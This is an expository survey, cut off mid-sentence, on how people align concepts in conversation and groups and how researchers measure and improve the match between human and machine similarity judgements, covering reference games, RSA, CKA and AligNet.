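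People are mostly unaware of how many others share their concepts. Participants in the similarity experiment expected about two thirds of others to agree with them, whether the true share was close to zero or 80%. Their guesses rose only for questions on which nearly everyone agreed. Someone with a very unusual view of finches therefore tends to think most people share it, and has no reason to ask what her partner means by "finch".

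### Agreeing on a description

People with different concepts still work together, partly because they adjust to each other as they talk. Psychologists study this with *reference games*, in which one partner describes an item so that the other can pick it out from a set. The best-known version, in *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986), used 12 tangrams, abstract black figures made by arranging seven simple shapes. Two students sat on opposite sides of a screen, each with the same 12 figures on cards. One, the director, had the cards in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to put hers in that order. Eight pairs did this six times each, with a new order every time.

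In the first round, one director described a figure as a person "who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". By the fourth round, this had become "the ice skater". Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last, and they had to speak about once instead of 3.7 times. The shorter descriptions still worked, since pairs put only 2% of the cards in the wrong place.

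The matchers contributed much to the descriptions. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs describe each reference as an offer that the partner has to accept before the conversation moves on. The matcher can accept by saying "okay" or simply by letting the director continue. If she isn't satisfied, she can ask for more, add something herself or propose a replacement. When one director compared part of a figure to an upside-down hat, the matcher asked whether he meant "the guy that's pointing to the left again". He said yes, and used her description in the next round. On this account, partners try to minimise their combined effort, so a director who cannot think of a good description may do better to offer a poor one and let the matcher improve it than to keep her waiting.

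The pairs usually agreed on a way of seeing each figure as well as a short name for it. The figure they called the ice skater could also have been seen as a ballerina, or as a person leaning left with a tail. In the first round, directors described 42% of the figures by both what they resembled and their geometry. By the last round, 77% of the descriptions relied on resemblance alone, which helps only a partner who can see it too. One pair never came to see a figure the same way and called it "your monk" and "my machine-gun", but they could still place the card because each knew what the figure looked like to the other.

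In 1996 Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark named such agreements *conceptual pacts*. *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) describes one of Brennan and Clark's experiments. People first referred to a shoe among other kinds of objects, and "the shoe" was enough. When the other objects were also shoes, people switched to something like "the pennyloafer". When the first set came back, many kept saying "the pennyloafer". Speakers who wanted only to be brief and clear should have gone back to "the shoe". Brennan and Clark concluded that the partners had agreed, for the time being, to think of the object as a pennyloafer.

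But habit could also explain why people stick to a name. Charles Metzing and Brennan tested both explanations in *When conceptual pacts are broken* (2003). Listeners first settled on names for objects with one speaker. Later, either that speaker or a new one used a different name for the same object. Listeners took longer to find the object when the original speaker changed the name than when the new speaker used the same words. Habit alone would have slowed them equally in both cases. But when speakers kept the old name, it didn't matter who was speaking, so listeners also seem to remember names regardless of who used them. Psychologists still dispute how closely people tie their expectations to particular partners.

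Partners can also come to share a way of thinking about a whole situation. Garrod and Anderson (1987), in *Saying what you mean in dialogue*, analysed 56 conversations between people playing a computer maze game, in which the players had to tell each other where they were. Some traced a path through the maze, while others gave a row and a column. These descriptions reflect different mental pictures of the maze, one as a network of routes and the other as a grid. Pairs tended to settle on one kind of description without discussing which to use. *The Challenge of Dialogue* opens with an exchange from the game in which two players have different ideas of where one of them is. They notice only when one grows concerned and asks, and a few remarks later they share an understanding of the location and a way of describing it.

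Talking can also affect how people sort things afterwards. In 1998 Arthur Markman and Valerie Makin had people build models from toy bricks, some of them in pairs who had to discuss the pieces, and then asked each person to sort the pieces alone. People who had worked together sorted the pieces more similarly than people who had not. This is better evidence of a shared concept than a shared name is, because each person sorted alone. But people had no firm categories for these pieces to begin with, and a conversation might do much less to change a familiar concept, such as that of a penguin.

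### Priming and reasoning about the partner

One explanation for these agreements is *priming*, in which hearing a word makes a person more likely to use it. Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod proposed in 2004 that this happens automatically at every level of language, and that partners who repeat each other's words also come to understand the situation the same way. Priming would explain how players of the maze game settle on a scheme without discussing it.

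Priming is less able to explain why descriptions get shorter, since partners could just as well keep repeating the long ones. Hawkins and colleagues point to a 1966 experiment by Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer in which listeners could not speak. Speakers shortened their descriptions if a signal showed that the listener was choosing correctly, but kept them long if it showed mistakes. Priming between partners cannot explain this difference, because the listener said nothing for the speaker to repeat. Practice cannot explain it either, because descriptions did not get shorter when Michel Hupet and Yves Chantraine asked people to describe the same figures repeatedly for somebody who would see the descriptions later. Another simple rule, repeating whatever worked last time, has the same problem as priming, because a long description that works should stay long.

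Clark and his colleagues think that speakers reason about what they and their partner both know. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) tested this by replacing the listener after six rounds of a tangram game. Speakers went back to long descriptions with the new partner and then shortened them again. Speakers acting purely on habit would have kept saying "the ice skater" to a listener who had never heard that name.

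Reasoning about partners explains pacts well, but it doesn't explain how a whole community comes to use the same words. The philosopher David Lewis suggested that conventions rest on *common knowledge*, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. *Minimal Requirements for the Emergence of Learned Signaling* (Spike, Stadler and colleagues, 2016) reviews computer simulations which suggest that a community doesn't need common knowledge. In simulations by Dale Barr, agents were more likely to reach a common system if they used only what they had learned from their own exchanges, and some populations reached one faster when agents had very short memories. Spike and colleagues conclude from their own comparison of models that a community needs a way to pass on what signals refer to, a bias against ambiguous signals and some forgetting. Simulations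 can show that simple agents could build a language without thinking about each other's knowledge, but not whether people do so.

### From one partner to a community

Hawkins and colleagues try to explain both pacts and conventions with a single Bayesian model. The speaker is unsure what words mean to her current partner, and also unsure how much people in her community agree about them. The model calls partner *k*'s system of meanings φₖ and the pattern across the whole community Θ. After an exchange *D*ₖ, in which she said something and saw which item the partner chose, she revises her beliefs about both:

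P(φₖ, Θ | *D*ₖ) ∝ P(*D*ₖ | φₖ) × P(φₖ | Θ) × P(Θ)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right is how well a possible system of meanings predicts what just happened. The second is how likely a member of such a community is to have that system, and the third is how plausible she found such a community beforehand.

The model explains shortening as follows. Suppose a speaker wants her partner to choose a square, not a circle. She has two words, and thinks each is 55% likely to mean "square" to him and 45% likely to mean "circle". If she says one word, she has a 45% chance of misleading him. If she says both, the chance that both mean "circle" to him is only about 20%. The chance that both mean "square" is about 30%. Otherwise the words contradict each other and he has to guess.

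His chance of choosing the square is 55% either way. But the model assumes that a speaker would much rather leave her partner unsure than make him sure of the wrong thing, so she starts with two words. Each success makes her more confident in each word, until one is safe enough alone and she drops the other to save effort. In 1,000 simulated pairs, the average description shrank from about 1.5 words to about 1. Real speakers probably give long descriptions simply because extra detail usually helps the listener. Hawkins and colleagues attribute the model's failure to capture this reason to its all-or-nothing word meanings, and suggest that graded meanings would capture it better.

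The speaker also learns a little about everyone else from each partner. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that people in her community share a name for a certain figure. If they do, 90% of them would understand "the skater", and if they don't, only half would. Before meeting anyone, she gives a stranger a 58% chance of understanding. If her first partner understands, the chance for the next stranger rises only to 62%, since the first partner may be unusual. If three partners in a row understand, it rises to 74%. Her confidence in a convention therefore builds slowly, although she can rely on a pact with one person right away.

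This leads to different predictions from two simpler assumptions about what speakers carry over from one partner to the next.

| What speakers carry over | First description for a new partner | Names across the group |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Stays short | Converge, but new partners often clash |
| Nothing | Long every time | Stay different |
| A little from each partner | Long at first, then shorter with each new partner | Converge gradually |

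Hawkins and colleagues tested the predictions with 92 people in 23 groups of four. Each person played a tangram game with the other three members in turn and could see on the screen when their partner changed. Descriptions got longer after each change, but the first description given to each new partner was shorter than the first given to the one before. Pairs in the same group also came to use more of the same words. There was no sign that agreement between partners dropped after the first change, as it should have if people had carried over everything. In the simulations, that drop was from 99% to 85%.

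Some of the shortening could still come from practice, because people may get better at describing tangrams no matter who is listening. But practice does not easily explain why different groups ended up with different names, and Hawkins and colleagues regard this difference as their best evidence against the practice explanation.

The model also predicts that partners will make only the distinctions they need. In a further experiment, 127 pairs used invented words such as "niwa" for eight objects that differed in shape, colour or texture, and shade. Some pairs regularly had to tell a light blue square from a dark blue one, and others never did. On the first trial, listeners chose the right object 19% of the time, about what guessing would give, but most pairs eventually built a vocabulary that worked. Their words came to reflect the distinctions their version of the game required. In the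 simulations, 79% of the words named a single object when agents needed fine distinctions, compared with 9% when they didn't. Partners who have understood each other perfectly so far may therefore lack a word for a distinction their next task requires.

All these experiments are short (the original tangram game took about 25 minutes) and use a fixed set of objects. *Meaningful Long-Term Thought Partnerships of Minds and Machines*, by Collins, Wong and colleagues, points out that people who work together for years develop specialised vocabularies. Most models of this kind choose from a list of phrases the researcher supplies, so they don't explain how collaborators form new concepts and then find words for them.

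### Why large groups end up with similar categories

Groups of people who swap partners can develop their own conventions. Garrod and Doherty (1994), in *Conversation, co-ordination and convention*, studied this process in groups playing the maze game. If a group's convention depends on what its members happen to say first, separate groups should develop different conventions. We might expect this especially in large groups, where more ideas circulate.

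In *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations*, Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola (2021) found the opposite. They invented the Grouping Game, which uses 1,500 abstract shapes that change gradually from one to the next, with no natural breaks. In each round, two players saw the same three shapes. One player had 30 seconds to type a label of up to six characters for one of the shapes, and the other had to work out which shape it described. Each player earned ten cents if the choice was right and lost one cent if it was wrong. Since no player saw the same shape twice, anyone who reused a label was treating different shapes as one kind of thing.

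The study placed 1,480 people in 80 pairs and 60 larger groups, with 15 groups each of 6, 8, 24 and 50 members. In the groups, players met a random member each round without knowing who it was or how large the group was. All played at least 100 rounds. Together they came up with nearly 5,000 labels, and each group typically adopted three to five of them.

Separate pairs shared only 6% of their labels, while separate groups of 50 shared 50%. These figures are the number of labels two vocabularies have in common, as a share of all the different labels in either. For example, two groups with three labels each would score 50% if they had two labels in common. Giving the pairs more time didn't make their labels more alike, and only made each pair more settled in its own system. The large groups also seem to have divided up the shapes in similar ways. The evidence is a test that found no significant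 difference among 15 groups, which is weaker than measuring the similarity directly.

Guilbeault and colleagues explain the result by *critical mass*. A few labels, such as "crab" and "bunny", occurred to many people independently, while most occurred to hardly anyone. Once about a quarter of a group has come up with the same label, the rest tend to adopt it. For example, if 40% of people would think of "crab" for a certain shape, the chance that at least a quarter of a group of 50 think of it is about 99%. For a label that only 2% would think of, the chance is practically zero. In a pair, one person is enough to reach a quarter, so the chances are 64% and 4%. Because there are thousands of rare labels, pairs often settle on one of them.

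So large groups amplify what most of their members would have said anyway. All the players were native English speakers living in the United States, so they probably brought similar associations to the shapes. Groups with other associations, or groups that include AI agents, might agree just as well among themselves but settle on different categories.

"Crab" might also have won because it suits the shapes better than other labels, but it often failed to catch on in pairs even when somebody suggested it. Guilbeault and colleagues then tested the idea directly in six more groups of 24. They trained planted participants, who made up 37% of each group, to use rare labels, including "sumo" for the shapes that people usually called "crab". Other players still suggested "crab" in every group, but "sumo" beat it each time, and the planted labels won for the other shapes as well. The six groups shared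 58% of their labels, while ordinary groups of the same size shared 35%.

These trials show that a determined minority can replace the category label that a group would otherwise have chosen. They cannot show exactly where the tipping point lies, because there were only six groups and 37% is well above the supposed threshold of a quarter. They also do not show that people would accept any word, because players in the earlier games had thought of "sumo" themselves.

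## How is the match between human and machine representations measured?

Researchers can find out which things a person or a system treats as more alike, though no instrument can read a concept directly out of a brain or a network. Marti and colleagues compared people this way by asking them whether a whale or a penguin is more like a finch. The same approach works for comparing people with machines, as Sucholutsky and Griffiths describe in *Why should we care if machines learn human-like representations?* Researchers show the person and the machine the same items, obtain the similarity of every pair from each, and compare the two sets of similarities.

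A pattern of brain activity for "sparrow" and a network's list of numbers for "sparrow" have no units in common, so researchers cannot directly measure how close the two are. But both systems represent the sparrow as more similar to some animals than to others, and researchers can compare these patterns of similarity.

### Obtaining the similarities

The simplest method is to ask for similarity ratings. In an example from Sucholutsky and Griffiths, people rated a pair of colours by choosing one of seven labels, from "completely dissimilar" to "completely similar", while GPT language models received the colours as codes and output a number from 0 to 1. But one person's "very similar" may be another's "somewhat similar".

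The *odd-one-out task* avoids scales. It shows three items and asks which fits least, which reveals the two that a person sees as most alike. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, use a collection called THINGS, with 4.7 million such answers about photographs of 1,854 objects. These objects form about a billion possible triplets, so the answers cover less than half a percent of them. To fill the gaps, researchers fit a model that gives each pair a similarity *S* and predicts the chance of each answer:

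P(*a* is the odd one out) = e^(*S*(*b*, *c*)/*T*) ÷ [e^(*S*(*a*, *b*)/*T*) + e^(*S*(*a*, *c*)/*T*) + e^(*S*(*b*, *c*)/*T*)]

A higher *T* makes the answers more random. Suppose *T* is 1 and the similarity is 3 for sparrow and penguin, 2 for penguin and salmon, and 1 for sparrow and salmon. People should then pick the salmon as the odd one out 67% of the time, the sparrow 24% and the penguin 9%.

Researchers can read the numbers a network computes for each item instead of asking it questions. They must choose which layer, or stage of processing, to read. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that this choice can radically change the result, as can the choice of region when studying a brain.

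### A worked example

Suppose a person and a machine rank six pairs of animals from most alike (1) to least alike (6).

| Pair | Person | Machine | Difference *d* | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow and penguin | 1 | 4 | −3 | 9 |
| Penguin and dolphin | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sparrow and dolphin | 3 | 6 | −3 | 9 |
| Penguin and salmon | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Sparrow and salmon | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Salmon and dolphin | 6 | 1 | 5 | 25 |

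The person puts the two birds together and keeps the fish apart from the warm-blooded animals. The machine's ranking looks more like a division between animals that swim and animals that don't. Spearman's rank correlation expresses the match as one number, where *n* is the number of pairs:

*ρ* = 1 − (6 × sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 44) ÷ (6 × 35) ≈ −0.26

A score of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and 0 means no relation. Random rankings of six pairs often score between −0.45 and 0.45, so real studies need many more items.

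Comparing tables of distances like this is called *representational similarity analysis* (RSA), a method that Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini introduced to neuroscience in 2008. In an early study, researchers showed the same pictures to monkeys and people, recording the monkeys' brain activity with electrodes and the people's with a scanner. For each species, they defined the distance between two pictures as 1 minus the correlation between the activity patterns the pictures produced. They then computed the rank correlation between the monkeys' distances and the people's.

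The odd-one-out task is another way to compare them. Among sparrow, penguin and salmon, the person would pick the salmon and the machine the sparrow. They would also disagree on the other three triplets, whereas random guessing would produce agreement on one in three on average.

The score depends heavily on which animals are in the set. Removing the dolphin leaves three pairs with a rank correlation of 0.5, while removing the penguin leaves three with a rank correlation of −1. Neither removal changes the order of the remaining pairs.

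### Comparing whole spaces

*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA), which researchers often use to compare networks, takes account of the size of similarities as well as their order. Each party's similarities go into a square table with a row and a column for every item. The researchers then adjust both tables so that every row and column adds up to zero. If *K* and *L* are the adjusted tables,

CKA = (sum of *K*ᵢⱼ × *L*ᵢⱼ) ÷ √[(sum of *K*ᵢⱼ²) × (sum of *L*ᵢⱼ²)]

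The result lies between 0 and 1, and equals 1 if one table is a multiple of the other. Rotating a similarity space or enlarging it evenly does not change the result.

In *Procrustes matching*, researchers centre both spaces, scale them to the same size, and rotate or flip one until matching items lie as close together as possible. The mismatch is the sum of the squared distances that remain between matching items. If *X* and *Y* list the items' positions after centring and scaling, this is the smallest value of ‖*X* − *YQ*‖² over all rotations and reflections *Q*. Researchers can also use the individual distances to find which items are out of place.

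Procrustes matching both scores the match and puts the items in a common space. Muttenthaler and colleagues separate these two aims and add a third in a framework for cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning. *Measuring* alignment means finding out how far two systems agree. *Bridging* means bringing their representations into a shared space, for instance to compare people along common dimensions. *Increasing* alignment means changing at least one system to make the two more similar.

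Researchers always make five choices: which items to use, which two systems to compare, what to record from each, how to turn the recordings into positions in a space, and how to compare the results. A claim that a network is "0.6 aligned with people" therefore means little without a description of those choices.

### The noise ceiling

People disagree with each other and sometimes with themselves, so even a perfect model of human judgement could not predict every answer. The *noise ceiling* is an estimate of the best score such a model could get. For THINGS, it comes from 30 people who judged the same 1,000 triplets. Avitan and Golan left out one person at a time, took the most common answer among the other 29, and checked whether it matched the missing person's answer. It matched 67.8% of the time. A model that predicts 60% of answers is therefore 77% of the way from guessing (33.3%) to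 the ceiling.

But this ceiling counts all disagreement as noise, whereas Marti and colleagues found that many people consistently hold different versions of a concept. If 68% of people always group the penguin with the sparrow and 32% always group it with the dolphin, a model that always answers "sparrow" reaches the ceiling but is always wrong about the 32%.

Averaging people's answers can also produce a ranking that nobody holds. Suppose the two rankings in the table came from two people. On average, penguin and dolphin would be the most similar pair, although neither person ranked them first. The averaged ranking correlates at 0.61 with each person's ranking, while the two people's rankings correlate at −0.26 with each other. A machine that matched the average perfectly would seem to match both people fairly well.

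### Similarity changes with context

In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden. When Norway replaced Poland, only 14% did. Poland probably drew attention to the division between communist and other countries, and Norway to the Nordic countries as a group. Tversky also found that people think North Korea is more like China than China is like North Korea. A similarity space cannot represent this, because distance is the same in both directions.

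The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same point about similarity in 1972 that Murphy and Medin later made about categories. At an airport, a spectator may group the luggage by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by owner and destination. A machine that matched the spectator's judgements would not help the pilot.

The odd-one-out task deals with part of this problem because each pair can appear with many different third items, so the results average over many contexts. They still don't show how people would group the same items for a particular job.

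Context also affects measurements of machine representations. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe research on the language model BERT in which the same units seemed to encode song titles in one set of texts and dates of historical events in another.

### High scores for the wrong reasons

Two systems can represent the same items as similar while relying on different features. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2023) built such a case in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. They trained one network to sort ordinary photographs into ten categories. They trained a second on the same photographs with one pixel added to each, in a position that revealed the category. They chose the positions so that categories the first network represented as similar had pixels close together.

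The second network sorted the pictures perfectly when they contained the pixel, but did about as well as guessing when they didn't, so it had learned nothing useful about the objects. Yet on pictures with the pixel, its RSA score with the ordinary network was almost as high as the score between two ordinary networks. On pictures without the pixel, the score was low. Using small patches in a similar way produced a network that matched activity in monkeys' brains as well as ordinary networks did.

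In these experiments the researchers copied the arrangement they wanted to match, and such an arrangement is unlikely to arise by accident. Their last experiment is more worrying, because they placed the pixels using only the ordinary hierarchy of categories. Pixels for living things were near each other, and among those, pixels for faces were near each other. A network trained on these images matched human brain activity as well as one trained on natural photographs. When the pixels were placed randomly, the match was significantly worse. Real features such as colour, texture and outline may well follow the same hierarchy, since a photograph of a dog is more like one of a cat than one of a ship in all three.

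Dujmović and colleagues say their results are not a criticism of RSA itself and don't show whether such confounds explain any published score. The remedy is to include items in which the suspected features occur separately, such as a wolf without snow. Muttenthaler and colleagues recommend combining varied natural items with controlled ones, and selecting or creating items on which models disagree most.

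### When the measures disagree

Muttenthaler and colleagues give an example in which similarity measures produce opposite results. One system uses 99% of its units for signal A and 1% for signal B, and the other does the reverse. Regression, which predicts one system's units from weighted sums of the other's, gives a perfect match because both systems contain both signals. RSA and CKA both show the systems as very different. With 100 units in each system and two unrelated signals of equal strength, the CKA score is (99 × 1 + 1 × 99) ÷ (99² + 1²), or about 0.02. Regression is better for measuring what information a system contains, and CKA is better for measuring what dominates its representation.

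*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes small networks trained to compute two features, one easier than the other, and warns that representational similarity analysis (RSA) can mislead when some features dominate a representation. A feature the system needs can take up little of the representation.

CKA is also biased when there are few items and many units. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that its common form can reach the maximum score on random data from unrelated systems. For two networks with *p* random units each and *n* items, the expected score is about *p* ÷ (*p* + *n*), which gives 0.9 for 900 units and 100 items. This happens because both tables show every item as very similar to itself and about equally unlike all the others.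 A corrected form removes this bias.

The items can also raise the score, because two pictures with similar pixels tend to produce similar activity even in an untrained network. Untrained networks can therefore look alike. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) proposed a correction for this. With the correction, two random networks scored 0.43, and a trained network and a further-trained version of it scored 0.72. *ReSi* (2024) compared 24 measures on six tests to help researchers choose one for a given kind of data.

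A single score also doesn't identify which concepts two systems share. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between translating one system's representations into the other's and matching their concepts one to one. For example, one system might represent rectangles by width and height, and another by area and proportions. Either description can be worked out from the other, but no concept in one matches a concept in the other. Dhimoila and colleagues found that training for either kind of agreement did not reliably produce the other.

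### Bowers and his critics

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues criticised such comparisons more broadly in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, published in 2023 with replies from other researchers. They argue that classifying photographs accurately and predicting people's errors and brain activity doesn't make networks the best models of human vision. These studies usually let many features vary together, so a good prediction doesn't reveal which features produced it. Controlled experiments change one feature at a time, and Bowers and colleagues argue that networks account for few of the results psychologists have obtained that way.

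Golan, Taylor and colleagues, in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, replied that networks are a language for stating hypotheses, so the failure of one network counts against that network and not against the whole approach. They added that, unlike psychological theories, networks perform visual tasks and make testable predictions about any picture. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) also defended networks as a general framework that can cover both the broad organisation of the mind and individual findings. Other critics said that a model of vision must at least be able to process images, and several thought that Bowers and colleagues wanted to abandon networks.

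Bowers and colleagues denied this in their response, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*. The first of the four approaches they recommend is to keep improving standard networks. But they called the ability to recognise photographs "a perk, not a barrier to entry", because a model that handles only line drawings can still explain how people recognise the parts of objects. They also pointed out that networks with very different designs and training predict human data about equally well, so good predictions don't show which account of human vision is correct.

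Later work by Golan, one of the critics, partly supports that last point. Avitan and Golan used each of 20 vision networks in turn to generate artificial odd-one-out answers. They then fitted all 20 to the answers, allowing each network's space to stretch and rotate, and checked whether the network that had produced the answers predicted them best. Even with millions of answers, it did so less than 80% of the time. That is far better than the 5% expected from guessing, so the scores do carry information. But they don't reliably identify the right network even when it is among the candidates, and with human data it may not be.

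This dispute is about explaining human vision, and a machine can work with people without seeing as they do. It doesn't need to share their visual illusions, for instance. The objection about confounds still applies to cooperation, because a machine that relies on different features than people do can fail as the wolf classifier did.

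## Do vision models group things as people do?

In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape about 96% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the time, did so only about 22% of the time, so it mostly labelled such a cat "elephant". Young children tend to use shape when deciding which other objects a new name applies to.

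The preference for texture came largely from training. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the training photographs in the styles of random paintings so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these images relied on shape about 81% of the time. Much larger models also relied more on shape, even without repainted images. In 2023 Google researchers reported 87% for ViT-22B, which has 22 billion adjustable connections. But a model that recognises objects by shape may still not group them as people do. For example, it may represent a cat as more similar to a cushion than to a fish.

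### The properties behind the judgements

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) studied which properties people and networks use to group the same objects. They took people's odd-one-out answers from the THINGS collection. The network was VGG-16, a classifier from 2014 that neuroscientists often study. They showed it 24,102 pictures of the objects and recorded the numbers it computed just before its final answer. In each of 20 million sets of three pictures, they counted the two with the most similar numbers as a pair and the third as the odd one out.

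They then described each object by its weights on a set of dimensions. No weight was negative, and most were close to zero. They calculated the similarity of two objects by multiplying their weights on each dimension and adding the products. A program adjusted the weights to predict the answers, which produced 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network.

Two raters judged whether each dimension concerned meaning (such as "related to food"), appearance (such as "green"), or both, without knowing which dimensions came from people. Most of the human dimensions concerned meaning. More of the network's dimensions were visual or mixed, and the same was true of four other networks. The raters disagreed on almost a fifth of the dimensions, which a third rater settled, but a check based on a language model's representations of text gave a similar result. The visual tendency was weaker in CLIP,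 a model that learns by matching pictures to captions.

A person and a network can give the same answer for different reasons. Suppose that for a person, a tomato and a strawberry each have a weight of 2 on "food" and 0.5 on "red", while for a network the weights are reversed. If the third picture is a blue van with neither property, both will pick the van as the odd one out 97% of the time. If the third picture is instead a fire engine as red as the fruit, the person will still pick it 96% of the time, but the network will pick it only 39% of the time.

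In the study's preprint, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) report that people and VGG-16 often made the same choice based on different dimensions. People's similarities correlated with the network's at 0.55 overall. The best-matched dimensions correlated at up to 0.80, but even dimensions that looked alike could cover different things. For example, on one that seemed to represent animals, the network gave very low values to some animals and high values to cages and mesh.

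The comparison is a little unfair to the network, because people chose deliberately while the researchers calculated the network's choices from its internal numbers. Mahner and colleagues leave open whether people also rely mainly on appearance when they first recognise an object. If they do, the difference between people and the network may come from what people add when they compare things.

### Retraining models on human judgements

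Vision models are worst at broad similarities, according to *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025). They capture the similarity between dog breeds fairly well, but do much worse with dogs and fish, which look different although both are animals. One classifier placed lizards near some plants and fruits that had similar colours, textures or backgrounds. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, while most vision models pick the cat because of superficial features such as the colour of the background.

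Lampinen, Greff and their colleagues at Google DeepMind and several German institutes tried to correct this by retraining the models. The THINGS answers cover too few pictures to train on directly, because a large model would have fitted those pictures too closely and lost many of its other skills. They therefore developed a three-step method called AligNet.

The first step produces a "teacher" that answers as people do. The researchers took SigLIP-So400m, a large model trained on pictures and captions, and left it unchanged. If *x* is its list of numbers for a picture, they computed a new list

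*x*′ = *Wx* + *b*

and chose *W* and *b* so that the new lists predicted people's answers. They fitted estimated probabilities, so if people would probably split 70 to 30 on a set of pictures, the teacher had to reproduce the split as well as the favourite. In a fuller preprint, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) report that this raised the model's accuracy on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%. They put the noise ceiling at 66.7%, so the model went from a third of the way between guessing and the ceiling to 85% of the way.

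In the second step, the researchers used the teacher in place of people. They used it to cluster more than a million photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 labelled categories. They then drew ten million sets of three pictures, each with two from one cluster and one from another, and recorded how likely the teacher was to choose each of the three possible pairs.

The third step retrains other models, the "students", to reproduce these probabilities. If the teacher gives a pair the probability *p* and the student gives it *q*, the penalty for a set is

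sum of *p* × ln(*p* ÷ *q*) over the three pairs

The penalty is 0 if the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly. If the teacher's probabilities are 70%, 20% and 10%, a student that gives each pair a probability of one third has a penalty of 0.30, while one that gives 60%, 25% and 15% has a penalty of 0.02. Another penalty keeps the student's connections close to their original values, so that the student retains what it learned before.

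To test the student models, the researchers asked 473 people to judge new sets at three levels of abstraction, with five people judging each set. A model's answer counted as correct if it matched the most common human answer.

| Pictures in the set | Models before | Models after | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| All from the same category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
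| Two from one category, one from another | 70.4% to about 93% | Up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The largest gains came where the categories were broadest, as the researchers had predicted. Some models scored higher than people, but this doesn't make them more human than people, because the human score in the last column is how often one person agreed with the majority of the others. A model that always gave the typical answer would beat most individuals.

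The relative percentages in reports of this work are easy to misread. *When AI "thinks" like us* (2025), a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, reports an improvement of up to 93.5% on the broadest judgements, relative to the model's own accuracy before retraining. A model that rose from 35%, barely better than guessing, to 67.7% would have improved by that much. DINOv2, which learns from pictures without labels, rose from 57.4% to 68.6%, a gain of 11.2 percentage points, or 19.5% of its earlier score.

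Retraining also made the models' uncertainty more like people's. On the broadest sets, the correlation between the models' uncertainty and how long people took to answer was between −0.01 and 0.18 before retraining and about 0.5 afterwards.

The students also improved at other tasks. Muttenthaler and colleagues gave them one labelled example of each category and asked them to classify new pictures. Across ten image collections and several models, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 cases. It also rose when the test pictures showed different types within a category than the training pictures did, such as new breeds of dog. On photographs that models often misclassify but people find easier, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. The press release's figure of 25% to 150% for such tasks is again a relative improvement.

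The researchers also looked at cases where a retrained model disagreed with a comparison model that had no human alignment. Every participant agreed more often with the retrained model. But the new judgements at three levels used ImageNet photographs, as the retraining had, so they are a weaker test of how the models handle unfamiliar kinds of pictures. Better scores on older similarity tests with other images partly make up for this.

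### Training with fewer categories

The match can also improve without any human similarity judgements. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, trained networks on the same ImageNet photographs but replaced the usual 1,000 categories with between 2 and 64 broad ones. They created the categories by finding the main directions along which pictures differed in an existing model's representation and splitting the pictures in half along each. Each split doubled the number of categories.

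Networks trained from scratch on eight categories matched the THINGS similarity judgements better than a network of the same design trained on all 1,000 categories. They did better for 82% of the objects, and larger, more modern designs showed the same pattern. Networks trained with broad categories on about 1% of the pictures also beat the 1,000-category network trained on all of them. The best eight-category network scored higher than CLIP and DINOv3, which were both trained on far more data, though Mehta and Bonner did not test whether that lead was statistically significant.

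Many of the broad categories came from CLIP, which had learned from captions written by people, so the categories might have reflected human concepts. Mehta and Bonner therefore made eight categories by hand from three distinctions: natural or artificial, indoors or outdoors, and small enough to hold or larger. These worked slightly less well than the CLIP categories but better than the original 1,000. Having few categories is not enough, since networks trained on categories based on the raw colours and brightness of pixels matched activity in human and monkey brains less well than untrained networks did.

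The measure, representational similarity analysis, gives more weight to broad distinctions than to fine ones. Most pairs of objects come from different broad categories, so a network that cleanly separates animals, food and vehicles will score well even if it mixes up the animals. The results for individual objects have the same limitation, because they compare each object with all the others. Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that people's ability to recognise fine categories must require further learning.

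### Letting context change the grouping

AligNet and the networks trained on broad categories still give each picture a fixed position, whereas people's judgements of similarity change with context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model that ignored context paired the two vehicles and left out the dog. People who saw the same three pictures with a deer as context left out the canoe.

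Born and colleagues made the measure of similarity depend on the context picture *c*:

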